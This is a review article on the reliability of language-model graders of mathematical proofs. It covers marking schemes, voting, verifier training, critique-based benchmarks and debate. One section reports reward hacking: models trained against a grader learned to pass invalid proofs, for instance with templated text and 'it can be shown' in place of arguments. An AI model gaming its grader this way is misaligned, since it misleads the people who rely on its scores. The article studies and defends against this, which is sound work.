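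The opposite error is to reject a valid proof because it is unusual or brief. Luong and colleagues found that their grader was sometimes too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions. A grader that expects the two-line proof for n(n+1) might reject the one that multiplies by 4, or object that it doesn't explain why two positive squares never differ by 1. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, usually about a customary omission, equivalent wording or notation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of errors in research papers, also notes that models confuse serious errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a symbol or two.

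### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models have closed much of the gap at olympiad level. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on IMO-GradingBench without reference solutions, asking only whether each proof was fully correct. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 85.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.2 percent. These scores aren't comparable with o3's 54.0 percent, because o3 chose among four verdicts, where guessing gives 25 percent, rather than two, where it gives 50 percent. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares an older and a newer model more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same solutions 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and on 90 proofs with human marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to the humans on every measure.

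Grayzel had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 200 olympiad proofs, giving it a reference solution for each. The published scores imply that it rejected 4 of the 57 proofs that experts had passed and accepted 25 of the 143 that they had failed. Experts had therefore failed almost a third of the proofs it accepted.

Awarding partial credit is even harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had graders mark them out of 7. Two experts agreed with each other with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even when given a marking scheme and a reference solution, and without them the best reached 0.53. The test used only 48 solutions and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, as *K2-Horizon* warns.

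Separate studies cover other levels of mathematics. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with human verdicts on 600 proofs in six fields. The grader accepted a proof only if it found no error in any of eight readings. Of the proofs it accepted, 8.7 percent were wrong. The rate ranged from 6.8 percent in analysis to 11.4 percent in differential geometry, but this difference could be due to chance. For research mathematics, *SnapJudge* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from machine learning papers. The model gave a high severity score to 12 of 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw, and to 2 of 13 that reviewers had called correct.

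| Level of mathematics | Grader | Invalid proofs accepted (%) | Valid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, with reference solutions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 7 |
| Textbook | Luna, eight readings | 7 | 21 |
| Undergraduate and qualifying exam, hard cases only | GPT-5.5 | 27 | 21 |
| Machine learning research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 15 |

The rows differ in too many ways to compare levels reliably. For example, the textbook grader's low false-positive rate is probably due largely to the eight readings, which also made it reject more valid proofs. The last row includes only 17 flawed research proofs, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percent.

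GPT-OSS-120B's false-positive rate, the share of invalid proofs it accepted, was about 18 percent on the full IMO-GradingBench, where Grayzel gave it reference solutions, and 61 percent on AdvancedMathBench, where it had none. The harder mathematics, the missing reference solutions and the selection of difficult cases could each explain part of the increase. Within AdvancedMathBench, harder mathematics alone did not lower every grader's score. GPT-5.5's balanced F1 with reasons was 58 percent on the qualifying-exam problems, compared with 65 percent overall, but GLM-5.2's was higher on those problems, at 68 percent compared with 63 percent overall.

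Experts sometimes disagree, so no grader could match all their verdicts. On Nader and colleagues' graduate graph theory proofs, an LLM grader's kappas with two of the experts were 0.48 and 0.50 for the plain prompt and 0.64 and 0.55 for the step-by-step prompt. The experts' kappas with each other averaged 0.68 and 0.61. By this measure, the LLM grader was only a little worse than another expert, although it struggled with subtle errors in definitions.

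The gap is therefore small for pass-or-fail grading of olympiad proofs and probably still large for advanced mathematics. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of First Proof's ten research problems in October, so the best current graders may be better than these figures suggest. But they also have to grade proofs by stronger models, whose remaining errors are likely to be harder to find.

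## How can LLM graders be made more reliable?

LLM graders err mostly by accepting proofs with gaps. Some remedies change the grader's input or how many times it runs, while others train it to look for errors. Most of the experiments use olympiad problems, which come with official solutions, so the results may not apply to theorems without them.

### Reference solutions and marking schemes

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader what a correct proof has to contain. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) measured how much this helps. Its dataset, ProofBench (unrelated to Vals AI's benchmark of the same name), uses 145 problems from six competitions. Three models each wrote one proof per problem, and five experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

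The experts graded proofs using marking schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from the reference solutions. They judged about 85 percent of these schemes reasonable. The experts could also give credit to a valid proof that used a different approach. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time.

Six models then graded the proofs with different amounts of information. The table shows how many points their marks were from the experts' on average:

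| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme alone cut the error by 36 to 54 percent, while a reference solution alone cut it by 4 to 21 percent. Only o3 did better with both than with the scheme alone. A reference solution shows one way to prove the theorem, but the grader still has to determine which steps matter and how much each is worth. A scheme for the theorem about n(n+1) can give 3 points for noticing that n and n+1 have no common divisor except 1. The grader can then look for that specific step and is less likely to overlook its absence.

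Without either aid, o3 scored weak proofs (those worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too high on average. It also gave strong proofs 0.8 points less than it did with the aids. The aids therefore spread the marks out rather than lowering them all.

Part of the gain may come from matching how the experts divided the points, rather than from finding errors, because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its marks moved further from the experts', even when the same model and prompt had produced both schemes. An evaluator who writes new schemes should expect a smaller improvement.

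Ma and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the choice of model matters much more than the information it receives. With a marking scheme, every model except GPT-4o had a smaller error than o3 had without one. DeepSeek-R1 improved by 1.54 points with the scheme, which is more than the gap between the best and worst graders in any column of their results table. The wording of the instructions mattered less. Telling the grader to follow the scheme strictly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini a little and made o3 slightly worse.

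Letting a model grade its own work also seems unwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, but did not overmark o3's. Gemini's proofs may be part of the reason, since DeepSeek-R1 also overmarked them, by 0.96 points.

A newly posed theorem has no reference solution, so it has no marking scheme of this kind. The evaluator can still use a stronger model, collect several judgments or train a model to find errors without a reference. A weak grader may not need the reference solution anyway. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests, the grades from GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with experts' grades when the models were given only the problem and the proof, because they often could not follow the reference solution and hallucinated.

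### Several opinions

Running one grader several times reduces random variation but can't remove a mistake that the grader makes every time. ProofGrader, the grader that Ma and colleagues recommend, takes the median mark from five runs of o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Taking the median lowered the average error from 0.98 points for a single run to 0.93, a much smaller gain than the marking scheme gave.

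Different models might make different mistakes. Grayzel tested this with three cheap open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, giving each a reference solution for grading the 1,000 olympiad proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Under majority voting, a proof passes if at least two of the three models accept it. Under unanimous voting, all three must accept it. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are valid, and recall is the share of valid proofs that the voting rule accepts. The counts below follow from the published rates.

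| Rule | Valid proofs accepted (of 341) | Invalid proofs accepted (of 659) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 277 | 63 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Majority | 311 | 107 | 74.4 | 91.2 |
| Unanimous | 265 | 45 | 85.5 | 77.7 |

Requiring unanimity prevented 62 wrong acceptances but also 46 correct ones. Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would have the best overall agreement with experts on 600 held-out proofs. It only tied with the other voting rules on agreement, but its precision was again higher, at 86.1 percent compared with 77.6 percent for majority voting.

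The three graders tended to accept the same invalid proofs. Individually, they accepted about 10, 18 and 28 percent of the invalid proofs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted only about 3 of the 659 invalid proofs, but all three accepted 45. DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone did nearly as well as the three together, because the other two overruled only 18 of its 63 wrong acceptances and also overruled 12 of its correct ones.

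On a sample of 200 proofs, a majority vote of cheap graders agreed with the experts exactly as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, at about a twentieth of the cost. The best single cheap models did as well as the expensive ones for 1 to 10 percent of the price. An evaluator can therefore afford to grade every proof with cheap models and spend the savings on experts. Requiring a unanimous vote suits a benchmark that publishes accepted proofs without further review, while a majority vote suits one where a person will read them anyway.

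### Searching for the right mark

Ospanov and colleagues have a model argue for every possible mark and then judge the arguments, whereas in a vote each run produces a mark from scratch. Their method treats choosing a mark as a multi-armed bandit problem, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others.

The model first writes a defence of each mark g from 0 to 7. In each round the algorithm picks one mark, and the same model, now acting as judge, rates from 1 to 5 how fair that mark is. The algorithm rescales the rating to a reward between 0 and 1. After trying every mark once, it always picks the g with the largest value of

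m_g + c √(2 ln t / N_g),

where t is the number of the round, m_g is the average reward for mark g so far, and N_g is how often the algorithm has tried it. The first term favours marks that have done well, and the second favours marks with few ratings. The constant c sets the balance between them, and Ospanov and colleagues used c = 0.25 and 16 rounds.

Suppose a proof that deserves 2 points argues, invalidly, that n(n+1) is not a square because n and n+1 cannot both be squares. In the first eight rounds, a mark of 2 earns a reward of 1, a mark of 3 earns 0.75, and the rest earn less. The algorithm tries 2 again, but this time the judge rates its defence lower and the reward is 0.5. In round 10, the value for 2 is 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13 and the value for 3 is 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29, so the algorithm tries 3 next. It does not try 7 again, because the defence of that mark earned nothing.

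Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models as graders in all and ran the bandit with four of them. The main test set was their 48 solutions with planted errors. They made these by choosing a target mark and then damaging a correct solution so that it would lose the corresponding points, which means that the location of each error is known. The table gives each grader's quadratic weighted kappa with the expert marks (the two experts reached 0.76 with each other):

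| Model | Majority of 16 runs, ProofGrader's prompt | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The reported gain of 26.4 percent over ProofGrader is the average of four relative gains, one of which is zero. The baseline is ProofGrader's prompt run on these models, not the original grader built on o3. The bandit improved graders that had been poor, but not the best one. The test set is too small to measure the gains precisely. The bandit also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, because both the defences and the ratings refer to them.

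### Training models to find errors

Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better grader. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a small model to get final answers right, which raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 30.0 to 47.5 percent. The trained model scored within a point of the untrained one on one test of proof checking and did worse on the others. Developers who want a good grader therefore train a model specifically to grade.

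Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this at the Chinese company DeepSeek with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. Experts first marked AI-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The model in training, called the verifier, saw only the problem and the proof. It had to list any faults and then give a mark s′. If the experts' mark was s, the reward was

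1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the response had the required format.

A verifier can earn the full reward without identifying a real fault. For example, it could correctly give the invalid argument about n and n+1 a mark of 0, but on the nonsensical grounds that 2n+1 might be negative. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier rates whether the faults are real and justify the mark, and the verifier's reward is multiplied by that rating. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed equally accurate. The 0.96 may be too high, because the verifier had been trained to score well with the same meta-verifier.

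The verifier then helped to train the model that writes the proofs. That model had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × (verifier's mark) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark) × (quality of its criticisms).

A worthless proof with an honest, well-argued assessment earns 0.24, while the same proof with a claim of perfection earns nothing.

As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to find errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the marking. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark passed this check, the proof received that mark. If no reported fault was confirmed, the proof received a 1. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training,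 and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts' judgements. However, if the verifier misses a proof's flaw every time, the proof enters the training data as correct.

In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, to imitate the verdicts and criticisms of a panel of other models. M3 earns a reward of up to 0.7 for finding the same errors as the panel and up to 0.3 for choosing the same overall verdict, so it can't do well by only guessing verdicts.

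The mix of training examples matters too. Kong and colleagues collected about 2,000 expert annotations to train a verifier, but most of the difficult proofs they had chosen were invalid, so a model trained on them could have learned to reject nearly everything. They balanced the set by repairing flawed proofs and adding the repaired versions that passed a check.

Proofs with planted errors are easier to produce, since a language model can insert the errors. Experts' marks for 50 such proofs agreed with the intended marks with a kappa of 0.78. After Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen models on such proofs, the smaller model's kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and the larger model's from 0.36 to 0.47. Both were tested on proofs with synthetic errors and were given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, both trained models' kappa stayed below 0.1. The training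 seems to have taught them to compare a proof with a reference, which is of little use for a new theorem.

### Choosing among candidate proofs

Developers also use graders to pick the best of several proofs, which requires finer judgement than pass or fail. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and had experts mark all of them. The proofs chosen by the grader ProofGrader averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62, while o3 reached 2.48 when it only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Such a grader can't rank two proofs with the same label. Part of ProofGrader's advantage came from its marking scheme, since o3 chose clearly worse proofs when it gave marks out of 7 without one.

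A lenient grader is almost useless for picking a correct proof from several attempts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested a small verifier that accepted about 79 percent of all proofs, though only 30 percent were correct. When it chose from 16 attempts, it picked a correct proof 33.2 percent of the time, while random choice did so 32.4 percent of the time. The verifier they trained with the help of Lean reached 35.9 percent.

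The strongest systems select the best proofs and revise them. DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs using the criticisms from those checks, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 checks. Experts gave its final proofs full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

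MaxProof, the search method that Chen and colleagues built around M3, takes more precautions against errors by its own grader. It starts with 32 proofs, checks each one four times and keeps the lowest of the four marks. In each round it picks four promising, dissimilar proofs and revises each twice, once to repair its faults and once to try a different approach. It stops early only when two proofs have full marks, because a single one could be a false positive. It then compares the top four proofs in pairs, with three votes on each pair. M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with this method. With a single attempt it scored 27 and 26, according to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter on software engineering. The extra points come from more attempts, repairs and selection together, so they don't measure the grader's contribution.

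Nvidia's system for the 2026 IMO follows DeepSeek's general plan but changes who does the checking. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained two versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra, one by having it imitate examples and one by reinforcement learning. Each version grades a proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if all 16 gradings give full marks. They tested this rule and some alternatives on 300 mostly difficult proofs, using a jury of three other language models to decide which proofs were correct:

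| Graders | Full marks needed | Invalid proofs accepted (%) | Valid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Imitation version | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| Both | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

Requiring unanimity worked better here than it did for Grayzel's three cheap graders. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of the eight invalid proofs that the imitation version accepted. The original Nemotron model, which is more lenient, would have rejected only two. A second grader is therefore worth adding only if it is strict enough and catches errors that the first one misses.

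A rule that rejects 81 percent of valid proofs makes sense in a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and the system can still improve or submit it, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search. A benchmark could not use this rule, because the scores would be far too low.

### When models exploit the grader's mistakes

Training and selection both favour proofs with high marks, including flawed proofs whose errors the grader missed. A search through thousands of candidates will find such proofs if there are any. Training makes the problem worse. If a grader overlooks the missing fact about common divisors, the model is rewarded for the invalid argument about n and n+1 and becomes more likely to skip similar steps in other proofs.

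MiniMax saw this happen while training M2, the predecessor of M3, with a single grader and a marking scheme. *MaxProof*, a MiniMax blog post about the same project, compares the training marks with those of an independent grader. The share of all proofs with a high training mark and a low independent one rose from 2.9 to 8.0 percent. The false-positive rate, which is the share of invalid proofs that the training grader accepts, probably rose too, because training should have made invalid proofs rarer.

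The proofs also changed in ways that had little to do with mathematics. Their average length grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Between 70 and 80 percent ended up with the same template, with numbered steps and a "Verification" section. The share that opened with "We are given" rose from 10 to 90 percent. At the hardest points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of an argument. The training score kept rising throughout, so on its own it would have looked like steady progress.

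For M3, Chen and colleagues built a grader with four layers of defence:

1. Simple rules give a score of zero to empty, repetitive or overlong proofs.
2. A language model strips out standard openings, step headings and verification sections, so that style has less influence on the mark.
3. Three graders mark the proof, two with a marking scheme and one without.
4. The lowest of the three marks becomes the reward.

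One grader works without a scheme because a model can learn to write what the scheme rewards. ProofGrader is vulnerable to this too. Ma and colleagues found that its worst errors included giving too many marks to proofs that copied the scheme's structure, even when their central claims were false. Taking the lowest mark rejects some good proofs, but Chen and colleagues accept this because rejecting a good proof loses only one example, whereas the model will learn to reproduce an invalid proof that earns a reward. They also discard groups of proofs with nearly equal marks, because the differences are probably noise. M3's good competition results are consistent with these defences working, but they don't show how much each one contributed.

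The same danger affects evaluation. Shao and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 competition-style problems when graded by their own verifier. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because, unlike the other two models, it had learned to write proofs that score well with such a verifier. The experts' marks for its olympiad proofs are much better evidence of its ability.

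Switching to a different language model helps only if that model doesn't miss the same errors. During the 2026 IMO, Nvidia's system estimated its own score at about 32 out of 42. Moshkov and colleagues later had their jury of three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) mark the proofs. The jury had taken no part in the search, but its total was also about 32. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two problems where both sets of models gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each. The strict acceptance rule did better, accepting proofs of the other four problems, all of which received full marks.

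That rule can fail too. Of the 25 proofs it accepted on Moshkov and colleagues' practice problems, one relied on an invalid symmetry argument that an explicit counterexample refutes. All three versions of Nemotron gave this proof full marks in all eight of their gradings. The jury of other models caught the error, which more votes from the Nemotron family would not have done.

If an evaluator publishes an LLM grader, developers can train models against it, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. Keeping the grader private and replacing it from time to time makes this harder. Experts should also check a random sample of the accepted proofs in each round. If the share they reject grows while benchmark scores rise, the models are probably learning to get incorrect proofs past the grader.

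## Can proofs be judged with no answer key and no trusted grader?

Answer keys, Lean's kernel, expert referees and tested LLM graders all give the evaluator some outside authority on correctness. A new theorem may have none of these, because nobody knows a proof, Mathlib lacks the definitions, and the model under test may be better at mathematics than any available grader. The evaluator can then have models criticize each other's work and ask a judge only whether a particular objection is right. Marro, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (ICML 2026) and called the method Critique-Resilient Benchmarking.

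### Witnesses, critiques and surviving answers

A witness is evidence of an error that a judge can check by reading only a small part of the answer. It could be a counterexample to a lemma, a wrong line of algebra or a pair of statements that contradict each other. For example, suppose an answer argues that n(n+1) is not a square because n and n+1 cannot both be squares. The equation 2 × 8 = 16 is a witness against this argument, because it shows that a product can be a square when neither factor is.

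A critique is a claim that something is wrong, together with its witness. Marro and colleagues allow three kinds:

- an incorrectness claim alleges an error in the answer;
- an ill-posedness claim alleges a defect in the question, such as two readings that lead to different answers;
- an obscurity claim alleges that the answer omits or hides steps that a judge would need.

The judge has a limited budget and upholds the critique, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. An answer is critique-resilient for a given set of critics, judge and budget if the judge upholds none of the critics' claims of incorrectness or ill-posedness.

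If the judge never upholds a false objection, an upheld critique shows that the answer is wrong. If no critique succeeds, either the answer is right or the critics missed the error. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and recommend the method only for subjects where wrong answers usually have witnesses. Mathematics mostly qualifies, but some mathematical errors are hard to show in a short excerpt. In First Proof, for example, ChatGPT attributed a non-existent theorem to a real paper, and a judge would have had to look through the whole paper to confirm that the theorem was missing.

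### One episode, step by step

Suppose model A must write a number theory question. It asks for a proof that n(n+1) is never a perfect square for positive n, and supplies the two-line proof as its own answer.

Rivals first challenge A's question and answer. If A had left out the word "positive", a rival could point to n = 0, and the question would be rejected if the judges upheld the objection. This stops a model from winning with questions that are impossible or that it can't answer itself.

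The question survives, and model B answers with the invalid argument about n and n+1. A could accept this answer, in which case B would win, but it attacks instead, giving 2 × 8 = 16 as a counterexample. The two models then debate for up to five turns each. B might repair the proof by replying that n and n+1 have no common divisor except 1, but under the judging instructions, a repair during the debate confirms that the critique was right.

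All the other models in the benchmark act as judges. If they are unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise a person reads the critique, the witness and the debate, and decides. If the person can't decide, the episode doesn't count. B also loses if it gives no answer, or if the judges uphold an obscurity claim.

Two of the rules can let an invalid proof win. Only A attacks B's answer, so B wins if A misses the error, even if another model would have found it. A also has to identify the actual error. If A wrongly objected that B's argument was circular, the judges should reject the critique, and B would win.

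### From wins and losses to ratings

Marro and colleagues rate the models with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each player has a strength x, and the odds that player 1 beats player 2 are e^(x₁ − x₂) to 1. Converting the odds into a probability gives

P(player 1 wins) = e^(x₁ − x₂) / (1 + e^(x₁ − x₂)) = σ(x₁ − x₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

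The function σ, called the logistic function, rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0.

In the benchmark, each match is between an answerer of strength β and a question of difficulty θ, so the answerer wins with probability σ(β − θ). Some authors set harder questions than others, so Marro and colleagues split θ into α, the author's strength, and δ, which measures how much harder or easier this question is than the author's others. This gives

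P(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ).

For example, an answerer with β = 2 facing an author with α = 1 has a 73 percent chance (σ(1) ≈ 0.73) on a typical question (δ = 0). On a harder question (δ = 1), its chance falls to 50 percent.

Adding the same number to every β and every α changes none of these probabilities, so Marro and colleagues fix the scale by making the β values add up to zero. They also assume in advance that extreme values are unlikely, because otherwise a model that won every episode would have an infinite estimated strength. The formula treats every question as equally good at separating strong answerers from weak ones, which more elaborate statistical models don't assume.

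The author's strength α combines two skills, setting hard questions and finding errors in the answers. Marro and colleagues considered rating these separately, but found that the results could not distinguish them. When B's answer survives, the recorded result is the same whether the question was easy, which should lower A's rating for setting questions, or A missed an error, which should lower its rating as a critic.

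To solve this, an evaluator would need some independent information about the critics, not just more episodes of the same kind. For example, the evaluator could give several critics the same answers with planted errors. Marro and colleagues note that disagreements between critics already contain some of this information, but they leave its use to future work.

### Eight models and 352 questions

The experiment included four weak or old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and four of the strongest models of late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale). Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. The other seven models attempted each question, which gave 2,464 answers. Many questions required a proof, while others required only a value. One of GPT-4o's questions, for instance, required a proof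 that the quotient of a Lie group by a discrete normal subgroup is a Lie group, and then the dimension of the quotient.

Models had up to five tries at setting a valid question. The four strong models succeeded in all 44 areas, while Phi-4 succeeded in 15 and GPT-3.5 in 8. The valid questions led to these results:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Scored episodes | 1,897 |
| Answerer gave no answer | 78 |
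| Author accepted the answer | 1,201 |
| Author attacked the answer | 618 |
| Judges unanimously upheld the attack | 566 |
| Judges unanimously rejected the attack | 10 |
| Judges disagreed and a person decided | 44 |

(The last three numbers, as published, add up to two more than 618.)

The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours judging 186 claims, including those from preliminary experiments, or about half an hour per claim.

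Marro and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82 between the answerer ratings and scores on three competitions that MathArena grades by final answer. They also fitted the ratings to four fifths of the questions and predicted the winners on the rest. The predictions were right 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for always predicting that the answerer would win.

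### How much the correlations show

These results are less impressive than they look because the eight models differed so much in ability. On the three competitions, the weak models scored between 1 and 28 percent and the strong ones between 82 and 98 percent. A method that ranked the strong models above the weak ones but ordered each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The published values are only a little higher, and their confidence intervals all extend below 0.76. The experiment therefore shows that the ratings can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, but it hardly tests whether they can order models of similar strength.

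The prediction accuracy has the same weakness. Marro and colleagues later had GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, grade the answers. According to its grades, a rule that predicted a win for every strong answerer and a loss for every weak one would be right about 82 percent of the time. The ratings beat that rule by 10 percentage points instead of 28.

Even a perfect correlation with these competitions would not show that the method measures proving ability, because models with similar answer scores can differ in how often their proofs are valid. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar answer scores but very different shares of valid proofs. Ratings based on expert-marked proofs by models of similar strength would be a much better comparison.

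Marro and colleagues also tested whether a weak model can settle disputes between stronger ones by having each of the eight models replace the human judges. The ranking of the answerers stayed the same with three of these judges, including GPT-3.5. With each of the other five, two adjacent answerers swapped places. Marro and colleagues conclude that weak models can judge very reliably. But people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 scored episodes, so replacing them could change at most 2.3 percent of the results, and almost any judge would have left the ranking nearly intact.

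In one published dispute, an answer confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, and the answerer admitted the mistake during the debate. GPT-3.5 wrote in its explanation that the critique was valid but voted for the answerer, which is a reason for caution about relying on such votes.

### Errors that nobody reports

A larger concern is the 1,201 answers that the question's author accepted. They make up 63 percent of the scored episodes, and no judge or person reviewed them. If the author and the answerer both miss the same error, an invalid proof counts as a win and the data doesn't show the mistake.

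Marro and colleagues reply that existing benchmarks also rely on imperfect substitutes for correctness, and that their method at least makes the weakness explicit. Evaluators can later run stronger critics on the same questions and update the ratings. Marro and colleagues also offer two pieces of evidence that the critics were already good enough.

The first is that GPT-5.4 agreed with 88 to 96 percent of each model's critiques, although the models' own answers were correct only 16 to 99 percent of the time. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But the published scores are consistent with nearly every critique having alleged an error. If so, the test shows that critics seldom raise false alarms, but not how many errors they miss. The low rate of false alarms helps explain why the judges upheld 566 of the 576 attacks they settled. Most of the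 attacks were probably right, and the judges weren't just siding with the attacker.

The other evidence comes from comparing surviving answers to the same question. If many wrong answers survived, some of them should contradict each other. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2 percent). The rate was 14 to 18 percent for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4 percent for pairs of answers from strong models. This is good evidence about final answers but weak evidence about proofs, because the invalid argument about n and n+1 reaches the same true conclusion as the two-line proof, and the two would count as compatible.

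Having experts check a random sample of accepted answers would measure the missed errors directly. If a sample of 60 contained no errors, the share of all accepted answers that are wrong would probably be below 5 percent.

The method also assumes that judging one alleged error is easier than judging a whole proof. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on research-level problems with GPT-OSS-120B. The model scored 0.68 at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones and 0.90 at telling real errors from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap could overstate the benefit, because the two tasks differ and some of the alleged errors may have been easy to dismiss.

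A full system also has to find the errors. Nie and colleagues have a model divide a proof into smaller and smaller pieces, look for errors in each piece, and then check every alleged error separately. They set the system to reject no more than 5 percent of valid proofs:

| Share of invalid research-level proofs rejected | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 36% | 43% |
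| Search for errors, then check each one | 58% | 60% |

The new method is much better, but it still passed about 40 percent of the invalid proofs. Nie and colleagues used weak models to simulate problems beyond a grader's ability, so stronger critics might catch more. In a separate test, the method reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's internal models had missed.

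Strong critics can also miss serious gaps. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system's critic accepted a solution in First Proof's second batch that human referees later rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited papers did not prove. When the developers later tested GPT-5.5 Pro on the solution, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified how serious the gap was only after reading the human proof.

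The critic also rejected every version of another solution that the referees passed with minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic that had seen the earlier discussion accepted versions of an incomplete solution seven times, while critics that had not seen it rejected all of them.

### Debate before a limited judge

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a weak judge of a debate between two stronger debaters may need to check only a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is.

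In their simplest protocol for this, debater A writes out the whole argument in small steps. Debater B names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step and the earlier ones it depends on. If the argument is valid, every step passes and A wins whatever B does. If it is invalid, at least one step is wrong, and B can find it by checking them all. Even in a million-step argument, B needs only 20 binary digits to name the step.

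"Doubly efficient" means that both the judge and the honest debater can finish in a reasonable time. Earlier theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real model has. In the new protocols, the honest debater can win with limited computing power, even if the opponent's is unlimited.

The theorem makes several assumptions that may fail in practice:

- A must write the argument out so fully that a person with enough time could check all of it. First Proof's referees found that AI proofs were often briefest at the hardest steps. Marro and colleagues' obscurity claims are a partial remedy.
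- Both debaters must be able to predict how a person would judge any step.
- The judge can be uncertain, but not systematically wrong. If people tend to accept a certain kind of false step, A can use it.
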